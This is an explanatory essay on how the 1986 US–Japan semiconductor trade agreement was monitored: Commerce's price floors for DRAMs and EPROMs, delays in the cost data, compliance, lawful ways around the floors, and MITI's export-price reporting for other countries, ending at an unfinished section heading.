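# Did the Monitoring in the 1980s Semiconductor Trade Agreements Work?

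## The chip dispute and the three promises of 1986

The US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986, formally titled the "Arrangement concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products", covered the pricing and sale of computer chips. The two governments signed it on 2 September 1986, and it was to run until 31 July 1991. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips below "fair value" in the United States, to monitor the prices they charged in other countries, and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. In return, the United States suspended three trade cases that threatened Japanese exporters with duties and other sanctions. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was responsible for most of the monitoring, though it could put pressure on private firms but, for the most part, could not give them orders.

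### Memory chips and the slump of 1985

The dispute centered on two kinds of memory chip, DRAMs and EPROMs. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the standard working memory of a computer. It stores each bit in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, whose level of charge represents a 0 or a 1. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and circuits on the chip must keep reading and restoring it. An EPROM (erasable programmable read-only memory) keeps its contents without power. The user stores a program by charging selected transistors, and can later erase it and store another. In June 1986 the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which decides whether imports have injured an American industry, found that Japanese and American DRAMs were essentially interchangeable, even in the spacing of their pins. Buyers therefore chose between them mainly on price and reliability.

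A chip maker's unit costs fall as its cumulative output grows. Makers produce many copies of a chip on one silicon wafer, test them and discard the defective ones. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of the chips work, so the cost of a good chip depends on the yield, the share that pass. Suppose a wafer carries 200 chips and costs $400 to process. Each good chip then costs $10 at a yield of 20 percent and $2.50 at a yield of 80 percent. Engineers raise the yield by finding faults in production, which they do mostly by making more chips. Economists call this learning by doing. It gives a firm a reason to keep its volume up even when demand is weak, because producing more now lowers its costs later. It also means that last quarter's cost figure tends to overstate what a chip costs to make today, which is a problem for a government that wants to tie the chip's price to its cost.

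Other features of the business push prices down in a slump. Firms spend most of the money up front on research and factories, while the materials and labor for one more chip cost little, so when demand is weak they cut prices and keep producing. They also have little time to earn the money back. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) lists a new generation of DRAM roughly every three years, from the 1K chip (1,024 bits) of 1970 through the 64K and 256K chips to the one-megabit chip of 1985. Douglas Irwin, an economist who served on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, writes as a critic of the agreement.

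Japanese firms entered this market in the late 1970s and dominated it within a decade. According to Irwin, the US share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. The Japanese makers were large electronics groups such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, many of them backed by a bank. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28 percent of their sales revenue on capital investment, compared with 16 percent at US firms. Their American rivals were mostly "merchant" firms, mid-sized companies that made chips to sell to others. IBM and AT&T made chips for their own machines. The American industry was divided on prices because IBM also bought chips in bulk and did not want them to become more expensive.

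Then, in 1985, US shipments of microcomputers fell by 8 percent after growing fivefold between 1981 and 1984, while chip shipments and stocks were still high. The price of a 256K DRAM dropped from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985, and that of a 64K DRAM from about $3 to $0.75. US merchant firms went from a pretax profit of over 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stopped making DRAMs in May 1985. In October Intel announced it would leave the DRAM business, and United Technologies shut down its chip subsidiary, Mostek. Motorola and National Semiconductor also left. Among US merchant firms, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small memory-chip company in Boise, Idaho, kept making DRAMs.

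Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, cites a US interagency estimate that weak demand accounted for three-quarters of the fall in American firms' revenue in 1985, and lost market share for only a quarter. Japanese firms also took losses and laid off workers. A dissenting member of the USITC pointed out that Japan's share of US DRAM consumption fell from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. But import figures understate the Japanese pressure on American firms, because DRAMs trade in a single world market. Heavy Japanese investment in capacity drove down the price American firms could get anywhere, whether or not the Japanese chips were sold in the United States.

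### The trade cases

Washington had already tried two milder arrangements. In November 1982 the two governments agreed to collect data on Japanese chip shipments but not on chip prices, because the Justice Department thought gathering prices might violate antitrust law. Joint recommendations a year later called on Japan to "encourage" its chip users to give American suppliers more room. Neither did much, by Irwin's account, and then a boom in demand drew attention away from the dispute. When the slump came, American chip makers turned to US trade law, which offered deadlines and penalties.

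Under that law, dumping means exporting at less than fair value. The Commerce Department calculates the fair value and the dumping margin, which is the percentage gap between that value and the US price. The USITC decides on injury. If both agencies find against the exporters, importers pay a duty equal to the margin. The natural measure of fair value is the price in the exporter's home market, and for 64K DRAMs Commerce used it for every Japanese firm with enough home sales at or above cost. For the others, it used constructed value, an estimate of the cost of production plus overheads and a profit.

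On this definition, a firm can dump without losing money. Irwin notes that the one Japanese maker with verifiable profit data on 64K DRAMs for the first half of 1985 had earned more than the statutory minimum of 8 percent. In the 256K case, Federal Trade Commission staff objected to how Commerce measured dumping. They argued that Japan's home market was competitive, that prices there would let firms recover their costs in a reasonable time, and that Commerce should use those prices instead of its own constructed prices. American officials were therefore disputing how to measure dumping before any monitoring under the agreement began.

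The other legal route was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which the US government may retaliate against foreign trade practices it judges unfair. The US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's chief trade negotiator, judges the complaint and negotiates the settlement. In 1984 Congress had widened the law, as the chip makers wanted, to cover the denial of "fair and equitable market opportunities".

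Four cases followed within six months. On 14 June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' trade body, filed a Section 301 petition over access to Japan, based on a comparison of market shares. In 1984 American firms had over 83 percent of chip sales at home, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in other markets, but only 11 percent in Japan, where their share had stayed near 10 percent since Japan lifted its formal controls in 1975. The SIA could point to past government barriers but to no current one. Skeptics in the administration answered that the big Japanese chip makers were also the big chip buyers, and that they supplied themselves and their long-standing partners much as IBM supplied itself. None of this, the skeptics said, was a government practice. The petition's weakness helps to explain why a share of sales was later the obvious thing to count, since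 there was no identifiable barrier for Japan to remove.

The other three cases concerned dumping. Micron filed a petition on 64K DRAMs on 24 June. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one on EPROMs on 30 September. On 6 December Commerce opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above without a petition from any company. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who had proposed this, wrote later that "shock treatment was needed in order to get some negotiating leverage".

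The leverage grew as the three cases advanced. The USITC made preliminary findings of injury in all of them, beginning with its *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1985) in August and its *Erasable Programmable Read Only Memories from Japan* (1985) in November. Commerce's final margins on 64K DRAMs ranged from 11.87 percent for Hitachi to 35.34 percent for Oki. Its preliminary margins reached 108.72 percent on the larger DRAMs and 188 percent on EPROMs. Final rulings on those two products were due on 30 July and 1 August 1986, and the negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July.

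They ended the cases with suspension agreements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension of investigation* (1997), Commerce may halt an antidumping case before its final ruling if exporters who account for substantially all of the goods agree to stop selling below foreign market value or to stop exporting altogether. Commerce suspended the EPROM case on these terms on 30 July, according to a later notice (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1997). It did the same for the larger DRAMs. The deal did not change the 64K case, which had already ended in an antidumping order.

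### What Japan promised

The United States sent the text of the agreement to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the body that then oversaw world trade rules. The text is in GATT's *Notification in Pursuance of Paragraph 3 of the Understanding* (1986). The main agreement is short, and the longest part is an appendix on how to report sales and account for the cost of a chip.

The promise on the American market was firmly worded. MITI was to collect cost and price data, by company and by product, on a list of chips that included static memories, microprocessors and microcontrollers. The reporting form had 35 entries for sales, from the invoice number to rebates, and companies were to supply each quarter's cost figures within 60 days of its end. If the US government believed that a company was selling below its fair value, and could supply supporting information, it could request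 immediate consultations, lasting no more than 14 days. Japan would "take appropriate actions" under its own laws to prevent such exports.

DRAMs and EPROMs came under a separate, tighter system. Under the suspension agreements, each Japanese maker sent its costs to Commerce, which used them to set a minimum US price for that maker every quarter, called the foreign market value (FMV). Commerce also had the right to audit the figures, according to *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

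The negotiators settled on much weaker wording for third-country markets, meaning everywhere except the United States and Japan. Japan would "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices" of the chips its firms shipped from Japan. The agreement's paragraph on these markets contains no product list, no agreed reporting form and no counterpart to "take appropriate actions", but it opens with the phrase "in order to prevent dumping". American officials believed Japan had accepted a duty to prevent dumping. Irwin reports that MITI later denied any such responsibility.

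The vagueness probably reflects how far apart the two sides were at the start. MITI did not want to make any specific promise about third countries, and early in 1986 it offered a price floor only on exports to the United States. The SIA rejected the offer because higher chip prices in America than elsewhere would have made the country a "high-price island" for computer makers, and American chip firms would have lost sales abroad as Japanese chips flowed there.

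On access to its market, the Japanese government promised to "impress upon" Japanese chip makers and users the need to buy foreign chips, and to set up an organization to help foreign firms sell. Both governments expected "gradual and steady" improvement, but the public text gives no target, baseline or method of measurement. Japan recognized the US industry's expectation that foreign firms' share of the Japanese market would reach "slightly above 20 percent" within five years only in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986).

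| Promise | Who was to collect the data | What the text provided for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No dumping in the United States | Commerce for DRAMs and EPROMs; MITI for the other listed chips | Consultations of up to 14 days; Japan to "take appropriate actions"; the US free to open new antidumping cases |
| Monitoring of prices in third countries | MITI | No specific remedy; general consultations only |
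| Better access to Japan's market | No collector named; MITI in practice | Problems to be "resolved in a timely manner" after consultations |

The governments agreed to consult at least three times a year for the first two years and at least twice a year after that. Either could call emergency consultations, which had to begin within 14 days. If the agreement was not meeting its objectives and emergency consultations failed to fix the problem, either side could end all or part of it with 60 days' written notice. The text does not provide for an arbitrator or a joint body to establish facts.

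Under the confidentiality clause, MITI was to classify company data as "confidential" where necessary and limit access to them. The text did not require it to pass the files to Washington routinely. If the United States opened an antidumping case on one of the listed chips, Japan would "encourage" the firms concerned to give Commerce the same data within 14 days of receiving a questionnaire. There was good reason for this caution, because a firm's competitors would like to see its costs, customers and prices, and during the negotiations their representatives often sat in the next room, advising the American side. As a result of the clause, American officials who suspected a breach outside the DRAM and EPROM system had to build their case from other sources.

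MITI had limited power to make firms comply. It relied on administrative guidance, which consists of requests that are not legally binding but that firms have reasons to follow. Japan told the GATT panel that its appeals to exporters to avoid dumping were such requests, and that when firms did not listen, it simply repeated them (*Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors*, 1988).

The real penalty was outside the agreement. On 31 July 1986 President Reagan declared, in his *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1986), that any failure by Japan to meet the agreement's "commitments and objectives" would be inconsistent with a trade agreement or an unjustifiable act. He also declared that the Section 301 case would stay suspended only as long as Japan met them. Including objectives made Japan answerable for results that the public text obliged it only to encourage. Less than nine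 months later, Reagan imposed tariffs on Japanese goods.

### Four tests of whether it worked

Monitoring, in the strict sense, means collecting data on conduct. Verification means using the data to determine whether a party kept its promise, and enforcement means imposing consequences if it did not. Under the same agreement, one of these can work well and another badly, so whether the monitoring of 1986 "worked" is four separate questions.

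One test is whether the data were accurate and timely. Timeliness matters more than usual because a chip can lose nine-tenths of its price in little more than a year, so a correct figure that arrives two quarters late may be more misleading than useful.

Another question is whether both governments accepted the facts. Even good data from MITI could not settle a dispute if the US government could not see it or did not trust it, and the same was true of American data for the Japanese government.

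A third test is whether prices or purchases changed because of the promise and not merely after it. This is hard to show because chip prices also rise when computer sales recover, and foreign firms' share of the Japanese market could have grown because Japanese buyers had come to need different chips.

The last question is whether the monitoring served the purpose behind the promise, which is hard to answer because people had different purposes. GAO found in 1987 that some in industry and government saw the agreement as a way to hold Japan to GATT rules, some as a way to bring market forces into Japanese chip production and buying, and some as support for a weakened American industry. A price floor that every Japanese exporter obeyed might satisfy people who cared about the rules, but it would do much less for those who wanted to rescue American DRAM makers, most of whom had left the market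 before negotiators signed the agreement.

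## Price floors for Japanese chips sold in the United States

The US government could check only one of the three promises, the one on American prices, against the companies' own books, and it could do so regularly only for DRAMs and EPROMs. The Commerce Department set a foreign market value (FMV) for each maker of those chips, which was in effect a price floor.

### How Commerce set the floors

The Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, printed the EPROM agreement in full on 6 August 1986. Seven producers signed it: NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Oki and the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments. The signatories had to account for at least 85 percent of US imports of EPROMs from Japan, and Commerce could require more firms to sign to maintain that share. GAO describes the same system of quarterly, company-specific price floors for DRAMs.

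The floor applied to the price paid by the first unrelated buyer in the United States. Without that rule, a maker could have sold to its own American subsidiary at the floor and let the subsidiary resell the chips for less. Commerce used the price after all discounts, including two that are common in chip distribution. In "price protection", a maker compensates a distributor for stock that has lost value. In "ship and debit", a distributor sells at a discount and claims the difference back from the maker. Chips under contracts signed in the month before the agreement counted as sold on the day they shipped, so the floor still applied to chips shipped in September at a price agreed in July.

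Irwin explains that Commerce set a separate floor for each maker so that low-cost producers could still cut their prices. A single export price would have stopped the most efficient firm from passing on its savings and would have sheltered the least efficient one. With separate floors, a maker that reduced its costs could soon charge less than its rivals for a nearly identical chip. But separate floors also gave every maker that wanted more sales a reason to report low costs, whether or not the figures were accurate.

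The agreement did not require every firm's EPROM floor to be based on its own costs. Only Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba had to report their costs regularly, because they had answered Commerce's questionnaire during the investigation, which NEC had refused to do. The other signatories could volunteer their costs, and Commerce would calculate floors for as many of them as it had the capacity to handle. It could assign the rest the weighted average of the floors it had calculated. A high-cost firm therefore did better by not volunteering, since the average would be lower than a floor based on its own costs.

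From 1987 each floor followed a fixed calendar. The table shows the steps for the first quarter of that year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July–September 1986 | The maker incurs the costs that it will report |
| By 31 October | The maker sends Commerce its costs and a record of every US sale, on computer tape |
| By 1 December | Commerce shows the maker its calculation |
| Within seven days | The maker and the American complainants may comment, in up to ten pages |
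| By 20 December | Commerce issues the floor |
| January–March 1987 | The floor applies |

Commerce had strong powers to check the figures. Each maker agreed to full verification of its cost and sales data twice a year, or more often if Commerce wanted. Commerce officials were already familiar with the companies' records, having spent parts of March, April and June 1986 verifying figures at company sites in Japan and the United States. If a firm missed a deadline or Commerce could not verify its numbers, Commerce could use the "best information available" instead, so a firm that withheld its data lost control over which data Commerce used. Commerce could also ask for monthly sales reports if it suspected a violation, and if it found an error in an old price floor, it could adjust a later one.

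Commerce could also show its calculations and a maker's confidential figures to representatives of the American chip companies under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. The exporter, the US government and the exporter's rivals could then argue about the same numbers. This was not possible for other chips because Washington had no routine access to MITI's files on them.

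A breach would revive the antidumping case. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor made this threat more immediate by asking the government to finish the EPROM investigation even after the deal, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in December. The law-review article *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 1992) puts the resulting duties at between 60.1 and 188 percent and notes that Commerce could have imposed them immediately if dumping resumed. Japanese firms had a good deal to lose, since they had supplied a quarter of the $405 million American EPROM market in 1985. Commerce never finished its investigation of the larger DRAMs, so a penalty on those chips would have taken longer.

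Under the main agreement, if the Commerce Department ended a suspension agreement because firms had violated it, that would not in principle count as a failure of the whole arrangement. The United States could therefore punish dumping in one chip and still hold Japan to its other promises.

### The cost formula and the effect of delay

The EPROM agreement defines the price floor as the chip's "constructed value" under US antidumping law and relies on that law for the method of calculating it. For the other chips, which MITI monitored, the negotiators set out the calculation in an appendix to the main agreement, which GATT circulated with the rest of the text. The two methods were similar. According to Bartl, the appendix used a profit rate of 8 percent, which was also the legal minimum in US antidumping cases.

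The reporting rules differed more. The EPROM agreement gave companies about one month to supply a quarter's costs, while the appendix gave them 60 days. The appendix included a 35-entry sales form, whose first entry covered nine features of the chip, including its density, speed and package. The EPROM agreement instead let Commerce choose the format and demand any information it thought necessary.

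To calculate a cost under the appendix, a company reported its materials, labor, overhead and yield for each of the three stages of production: making the wafers, assembling the chips in their packages, and testing them. It then added general expenses (selling costs, interest, administration and a share of research and development) and the profit.

Several of the appendix's rules guard against a cost figure that is too low. A company could not shift production of a monitored chip to its cheapest plant to report an abnormally low cost. It could not spread the cost of its equipment over more years than the tax code allowed, or assign the chip's costs to other products. General expenses had to equal at least 10 percent of the manufacturing cost, even if the company spent less. These rules make sense if the negotiators expected exporters to understate their costs to get a lower price floor.

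Suppose a chip costs $2.00 to manufacture. General expenses at the 10 percent minimum add $0.20, which brings the cost of production to $2.20. A profit of 8 percent on that sum adds $0.176, and the floor is $2.376. In general, if *M* is the manufacturing cost, the lowest possible floor is

*M* × 1.10 × 1.08 = 1.188 × *M*

or almost 19 percent above what the chip costs to make.

This is a reasonable estimate of a full-cost price in the quarter when the company incurred the costs. But the floor took effect two quarters later, and chip costs fall quickly as yields improve. If the cost falls by 10 percent a quarter, the chip costs $1.62 to manufacture after two quarters, and the same formula would give a floor of $1.92. The floor in force is still $2.376, about 23 percent higher. The company would be in breach if it charged $2.00, even though that price is 12 percent above its current manufacturing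 cost and general expenses.

The faster makers learn to cut costs, the more the floor exceeds its up-to-date level. If costs fall by a share *d* each quarter and the data are *k* quarters old, the floor is 1/(1 − *d*)^*k* times that level. With costs falling by 20 percent a quarter, which is more likely early in a chip's life, a two-quarter delay makes the floor 56 percent too high. The system therefore worked worst for the newest chips, because makers were learning fastest on them.

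The EPROM agreement partly dealt with this problem. A maker could report the cost reductions it expected in the quarter when it filed its data, for example from better yields or smaller chips, and Commerce could choose to take them into account. Even with full credit for the forecast, the cost figure would still be one quarter behind the sales it governed, so the floor in the example would be 11 percent too high instead of 23 percent. The allowance also created a risk, because an optimistic forecast would lower the floor and Commerce could verify it only afterwards.

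Bartl cites the economist Kenneth Flamm's criticism that Commerce ignored learning by doing when it set fair values. A chip maker's costs fall as it gains production experience, so it may sensibly price a new product below its current cost and recover the losses later. A floor based on current cost forbids such pricing even if the cost data are accurate and timely. Defenders of the floors could reply that a firm with a rich parent company can also use low introductory prices to drive out a rival that cannot afford the same losses, and that American firms had left the DRAM business after such a period of low prices. Commerce could not distinguish these two cases using cost data alone.

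### The first floors and the price shock

The floors started badly. The Commerce Department issued the first ones in August 1986, and by late September the US price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled, according to Irwin. Bartl reports that prices for the chips under the floors initially rose to three or four times their earlier level, but Irwin's figure is more useful because it refers to a specific chip and date. The floors almost certainly caused the increase, since demand was still weak and a recovery in computer sales cannot explain a rise of that size within a few weeks.

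The increase shocked American computer makers. They had taken the high dumping margins from earlier in the year for a bargaining tool and had not expected to pay prices based on them. Their trade associations warned that members might have to move production abroad, and one wrote to the commerce secretary asking for a different method of setting the floors.

GAO blames the high first floors on the Japanese makers, who at first refused to supply cost data. Irwin says that Commerce used old production data. The EPROM agreement supports both explanations, but it supports Irwin's more strongly. It based the first floors, which ran until 15 October, on information from the dumping investigation. Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba had submitted that information in January and February 1986, so their cost data were at least five months old when the floors took effect, and would have been that old even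 if the makers had cooperated fully with the investigation.

In the EPROM case, NEC's refusal to give Commerce any information probably made matters worse, as did the incomplete first answers from the other three companies. The best-documented price jump was in DRAMs, but the two cases followed similar schedules. Commerce announced preliminary margins for both in March 1986, so the DRAM figures behind those margins were also months old by August.

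Old data also cannot explain the whole increase, because the agreement was meant to raise prices to some extent. In March, Commerce had calculated an average dumping margin of 39.68 percent on 256K and one-megabit DRAMs. If every maker had raised its prices to the fair value in that calculation, the average price would have risen by about 40 percent. If the market price had meanwhile fallen by another 30 percent, the same floor would have been twice the market price. On these assumptions, it takes both the intended correction and the out-of-date figures to produce a doubling.

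The SIA wanted to calm the computer makers, so it brought better data to Commerce, and prices came down when the next floors appeared. For EPROMs, those floors took effect on 16 October and were based on data that makers had to submit by 20 August. The worst period therefore lasted about eleven weeks, long enough for buyers to look for other suppliers, and some found them abroad. One electronics company's spokesman told GAO that "no U.S. sales were ever made" at the first floor prices. If that is even roughly true, the official prices no longer matched actual prices in the market that Commerce was monitoring.

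### Whether the makers complied

In April 1987, GAO reported that Japanese firms were complying satisfactorily with the ban on dumping in the United States. Most of the industry and government officials it interviewed agreed that the signatories had not sold DRAMs or EPROMs there below their price floors. This is the best evidence that any part of the price monitoring worked as designed. It is more credible because GAO found in the same report that Japan was failing on its other two promises, and because many of the people interviewed had strong reasons to complain about Japanese pricing.

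However, GAO did not audit the makers' costs itself. It conducted its review in March and April 1987, mainly through interviews, including one with a MITI representative, and relied on information from Commerce, the US Trade Representative and private companies. GAO therefore found that Commerce's data showed compliance and that informed people believed the data. If a maker had hidden some of its costs from Commerce, GAO would not have discovered it.

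Some evidence also suggests that compliance was weaker early on. Irwin reports that Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reputedly among the firms least willing to keep to its floor on sales to the United States, even though its American parent still made DRAMs and stood to gain from higher prices. Irwin nevertheless concludes that dumping in the American market had stopped by early 1987, and credits MITI's export controls. On that account, Commerce's floors defined what counted as a breach, while MITI's pressure on the firms did much to prevent breaches.

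The larger limit was that the makers could comply while American buyers still paid less than the floor. The signatories had promised to respect the floor on their own sales to American buyers, and their reports of US sales did not include chips that buyers bought from brokers abroad. GAO found that an unknown quantity of chips was reaching American companies this way at cut-rate prices, some of it through the gray market and smuggling.

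Compliance also became easier over time. By mid-1987 a shortage had pushed US DRAM prices well above the floors, and they were still above them in 1989. When customers would pay more than the floor price, makers did not need monitoring to stop them from selling below it. The real test of the floors was therefore the first year or so, when demand was weak and makers with unsold chips had a reason to cheat.

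### Lawful ways around the floors

Makers and buyers could also avoid the floors without breaking any rule. In August 1986, within weeks of the trade agreement, Motorola agreed to buy finished dies (the bare chips cut from a wafer) from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia, and ship them to the United States. Irwin says the purpose was to avoid the floors.

The drafters had foreseen part of this. During the EPROM investigation, the US Customs Service told Commerce that chips with Japanese dies were arriving from assembly plants in other countries. Commerce decided that these were still Japanese EPROMs, because the processed die already has all the electronic properties that make the chip an EPROM. The agreement therefore covered Japanese dies wherever they were assembled.

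Even when an agreement covered a product, it did not always control the product's price. Each signatory had promised not to sell below its floor to unrelated buyers in the United States. A sale of dies for assembly in Malaysia did not obviously fall under that promise, and the company that then shipped the chips to America had not signed an agreement. The EPROM agreement let Commerce consider imports from all sources, including a reseller's purchase price, when judging whether the agreement was still working. Commerce could therefore notice such trade and perhaps end the agreement over it, but this provision did not set a floor for the reseller.

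Moving wafer fabrication out of Japan avoided the floors more completely, because a chip fabricated elsewhere was not a Japanese chip under these rules. According to Irwin, Japanese firms opened new production lines in the United States to avoid the floors, and Bartl adds that NEC increased its capacity in Scotland for the same reason. A factory takes much longer to arrange than an assembly contract and costs far more, so mainly large firms that expected the floors to last could do this. The result was not necessarily bad for the United States, which gained factories, but it meant that a growing part of the Japanese makers' output would fall outside the monitoring even if every report to Commerce was accurate.

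American computer makers could also avoid the price floor, because it applied to chips and not to the machines that contained them. A company that assembled its computers abroad could buy DRAMs at the lower foreign price and import the finished product. This made the threat to move production overseas credible.

New products also made it unclear which chips the rules covered. Commerce decided early on that the EPROM rules applied to a version of the chip that users could program only once. In 1992 it added certain flash memories, which were based on the EPROM and which a 1997 U.S. Department of Commerce notice calls "later-developed products". When an agreement lists the products it covers, someone needs the authority to decide whether new ones count, or makers can avoid the rules by improving the chip.

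### What replaced the floors in 1991

As the 1986 agreement neared its end, the American industry no longer wanted to keep the system unchanged. In October 1990 the SIA and a group of large computer makers that had campaigned against the floors issued a joint proposal. Irwin reports that they called the antidumping provisions a success but wanted Commerce to stop collecting cost and price data and to stop issuing floors for DRAMs and EPROMs. In place of the floors, they asked for a "fast track" for new dumping complaints.

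The 1991 agreement dropped the floors, and the U.S. Department of Commerce amended the EPROM suspension agreement that August. Under the new system, makers kept their cost and price records ready, and an American company that suspected dumping could file a case. The best description of this system comes from a December 1996 deal between the two countries' chip industries, which Commerce calls similar to the 1991 system. Under that deal, makers of certain flash memories would collect each product's cost, home price and export price. If a new case began, they would hand over the data within 14 days of receiving a questionnaire.

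The 1986 agreement already had the same 14-day period for the chips that MITI monitored. In 1991 the two sides in effect modeled the rules for the chips that had been under the strict procedure on that lighter one.

Two weeks would have been much faster than the original EPROM investigation. Commerce had sent its questionnaires on 2 December 1985 and received the last supplementary answers from the three cooperating firms on 18 February 1986, eleven weeks later. Ten months passed between the American companies' petition and the suspension agreement. Prices could fall by more than half in that time, so a remedy in a slow case might come only after the injured company had left the business.

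The new system also avoided the worst fault of the floors, which was that an out-of-date cost figure could push up the price for every buyer. Commerce no longer set minimum prices in advance, so a maker could cut its price as soon as its costs fell, provided it could defend the price later from its records. Most of the expense of calculating and verifying costs would arise only when somebody complained.

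In exchange, the Commerce Department gave up its twice-yearly checks of the chipmakers' accounts. Those checks had given it a chance to find false figures while they were recent and to learn how each company kept its books. Under the fast track, the department relied on rival companies to detect dumping, and they could see a low price but not whether the seller's costs justified it. The arrangement suited an industry whose companies watched their competitors closely and had money for lawyers, but it would have done less for a small producer that could not afford to bring a case.

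The last version involved no government monitoring until someone complained. The two industries made their 1996 deal conditional on the end of the EPROM suspension agreement, and the American companies that had brought the original case withdrew their petition. Commerce closed the case on 27 May 1997, almost eleven years after setting the first price floors.

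## Monitoring export prices in other countries

The Commerce Department's price floors covered only the chips that Japanese makers sold to American buyers. For sales everywhere else, the two governments relied on MITI, which had promised to monitor costs and export prices "as appropriate". MITI set up a large reporting system and asked the makers to produce fewer chips when prices abroad stayed low. Less than seven months after the signing, the United States declared that Japan had broken the promise. A year later, a GATT panel ruled that Japan's efforts to keep the promise had violated world trade rules.

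### Why the American industry wanted other countries covered

The SIA had insisted that the agreement cover other countries, to keep America from becoming a "high-price island" and to protect its members' sales abroad. Within two months of the signing, American chip makers and buyers were both complaining that Japanese chips were still cheap in other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Makers Press for Hard Line on Japan*. They described three tiers of prices, with American buyers paying the most.

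Another reason the US government gave was that chips sold cheaply abroad could come back to America. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, rejected this argument before the GATT panel. It said the same reasoning would let any country control its worldwide exports of any product to protect one market.

MITI had met the same problem 25 years earlier, as *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) describes. American transistor makers asked Washington for import quotas in 1959, and the next year MITI set quotas and floor prices on transistor radios bound for the United States. It could cancel the quota of a firm that sold below the floor or shipped through a third country. Manufacturers in Hong Kong then bought Japanese transistors, built their own radios and sold them in America for $6 less than equivalent Japanese radios. In May 1962 MITI suspended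 transistor exports to Hong Kong. Britain, which governed Hong Kong, threatened to block imports of Japanese cotton cloth into the colony, and a few months later MITI agreed to limit the quantity of transistors instead. By 1971 Japan was restraining its radio exports to 29 countries. A price floor for one product in one market had led to controls on components and on trade with many other countries, and to a dispute with Britain, which had no part in the original deal.

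### Licences, price reports and warnings

Japan already required export licences for semiconductors because of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from communist countries. From November 1986 MITI also used the licence applications to check prices. Makers reported their costs periodically, and exporters reported their prices. An exporter that had not made the chips had to declare where they came from, so MITI could trace a low price to its source.

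The system covered 16 markets, including West Germany, Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore and Brazil. Japan told the GATT panel that these 16 markets accounted for 97 percent of its semiconductor exports and that it had left out the smallest markets only to save work.

At first, exporters needed a licence only for shipments worth more than ¥1 million, and some avoided the check by splitting a contract into several small consignments. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to ¥50,000. According to Japan's figures, the average export price of a 256K DRAM to Europe that month was about ¥307. At that price, an exporter could ship roughly 3,250 chips without a licence under the old threshold, but only about 160 under the new one. The number of applications almost doubled. Processing took from a couple of weeks to several months, and MITI had no deadline.

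An exporter who filed no price report, or a false one, risked up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥200,000. The panel called these penalties heavy, but the maximum fine would have bought only about 650 DRAMs at the January price. An exporter who truthfully reported a price far below cost broke no rule, and Japan maintained that MITI never refused a licence because of a price.

When MITI saw a price "extremely below costs", it told the company and expressed concern. It also called makers and exporters to meetings in September 1986 and in March and May 1987, asked them not to dump, and pointed out the likely consequences if they did. Japan argued that this had value even without legal force, because MITI was a neutral party that knew every firm's costs and could assure each maker that its rivals were not secretly undercutting it. This is reasonable, because a firm that expects its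 rivals to cheat has little reason to keep its own prices up.

In some respects MITI had better data than the Commerce Department, because it received price reports from traders as well as makers, before the goods left Japan. But the two governments used different tests, so they could have disagreed about a sale even if they had shared every invoice. Commerce's fair value included a profit, while MITI acted only on prices "extremely" below cost, and Japan did not tell the panel how far below cost that meant. If the chip in the earlier example, with a production cost of $2.20 and a floor of $2.376, had sold for $2.10, an American official would have called the sale dumping, while a MITI official could have seen no need for a warning.

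### Brokers, split shipments and car trunks

The agreement did not control prices inside Japan, and the American price floors helped push those prices down. Japan told the GATT panel that when its chipmakers raised their prices in the United States in the summer of 1986, they sold fewer chips there, and the unsold chips went onto the Japanese market, where prices dropped quickly. Brokers bought chips in Japan and resold them abroad. At the same time, American companies facing high prices at home looked for chips in Southeast Asia.

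This is the gray market, in which brokers resell genuine chips outside the makers' sales channels. It made responsibility hard to assign. A maker that sold to a broker in Osaka had made a domestic sale at the domestic price, which the agreement did not forbid, and the broker who exported the chips had no production costs. MITI's rule on declaring the chips' origin dealt with part of this problem. In February 1987, MITI also began asking for extra documents because some traders seemed to be cheating through "package deals", presumably by selling chips together with other goods to hide the real chip price.

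Some chips went on to the United States. Irwin repeats stories, which he presents as anecdotes, of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the American border by car. A car trunk was said to hold about 25,000 chips, so with a price gap of around $2 a chip, one trip was worth about $50,000 before expenses.

The size of the trade was hard to measure partly because neither government's records fully covered it. MITI tracked chips only to their first foreign buyer, and the makers' reports to Commerce covered only their own American sales. If a broker shipped a chip to Hong Kong and a smuggler later drove it into the United States from Mexico, MITI would have recorded an export to Hong Kong, and the U.S. government would have had no record of the chip.

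### Cutting output to raise prices

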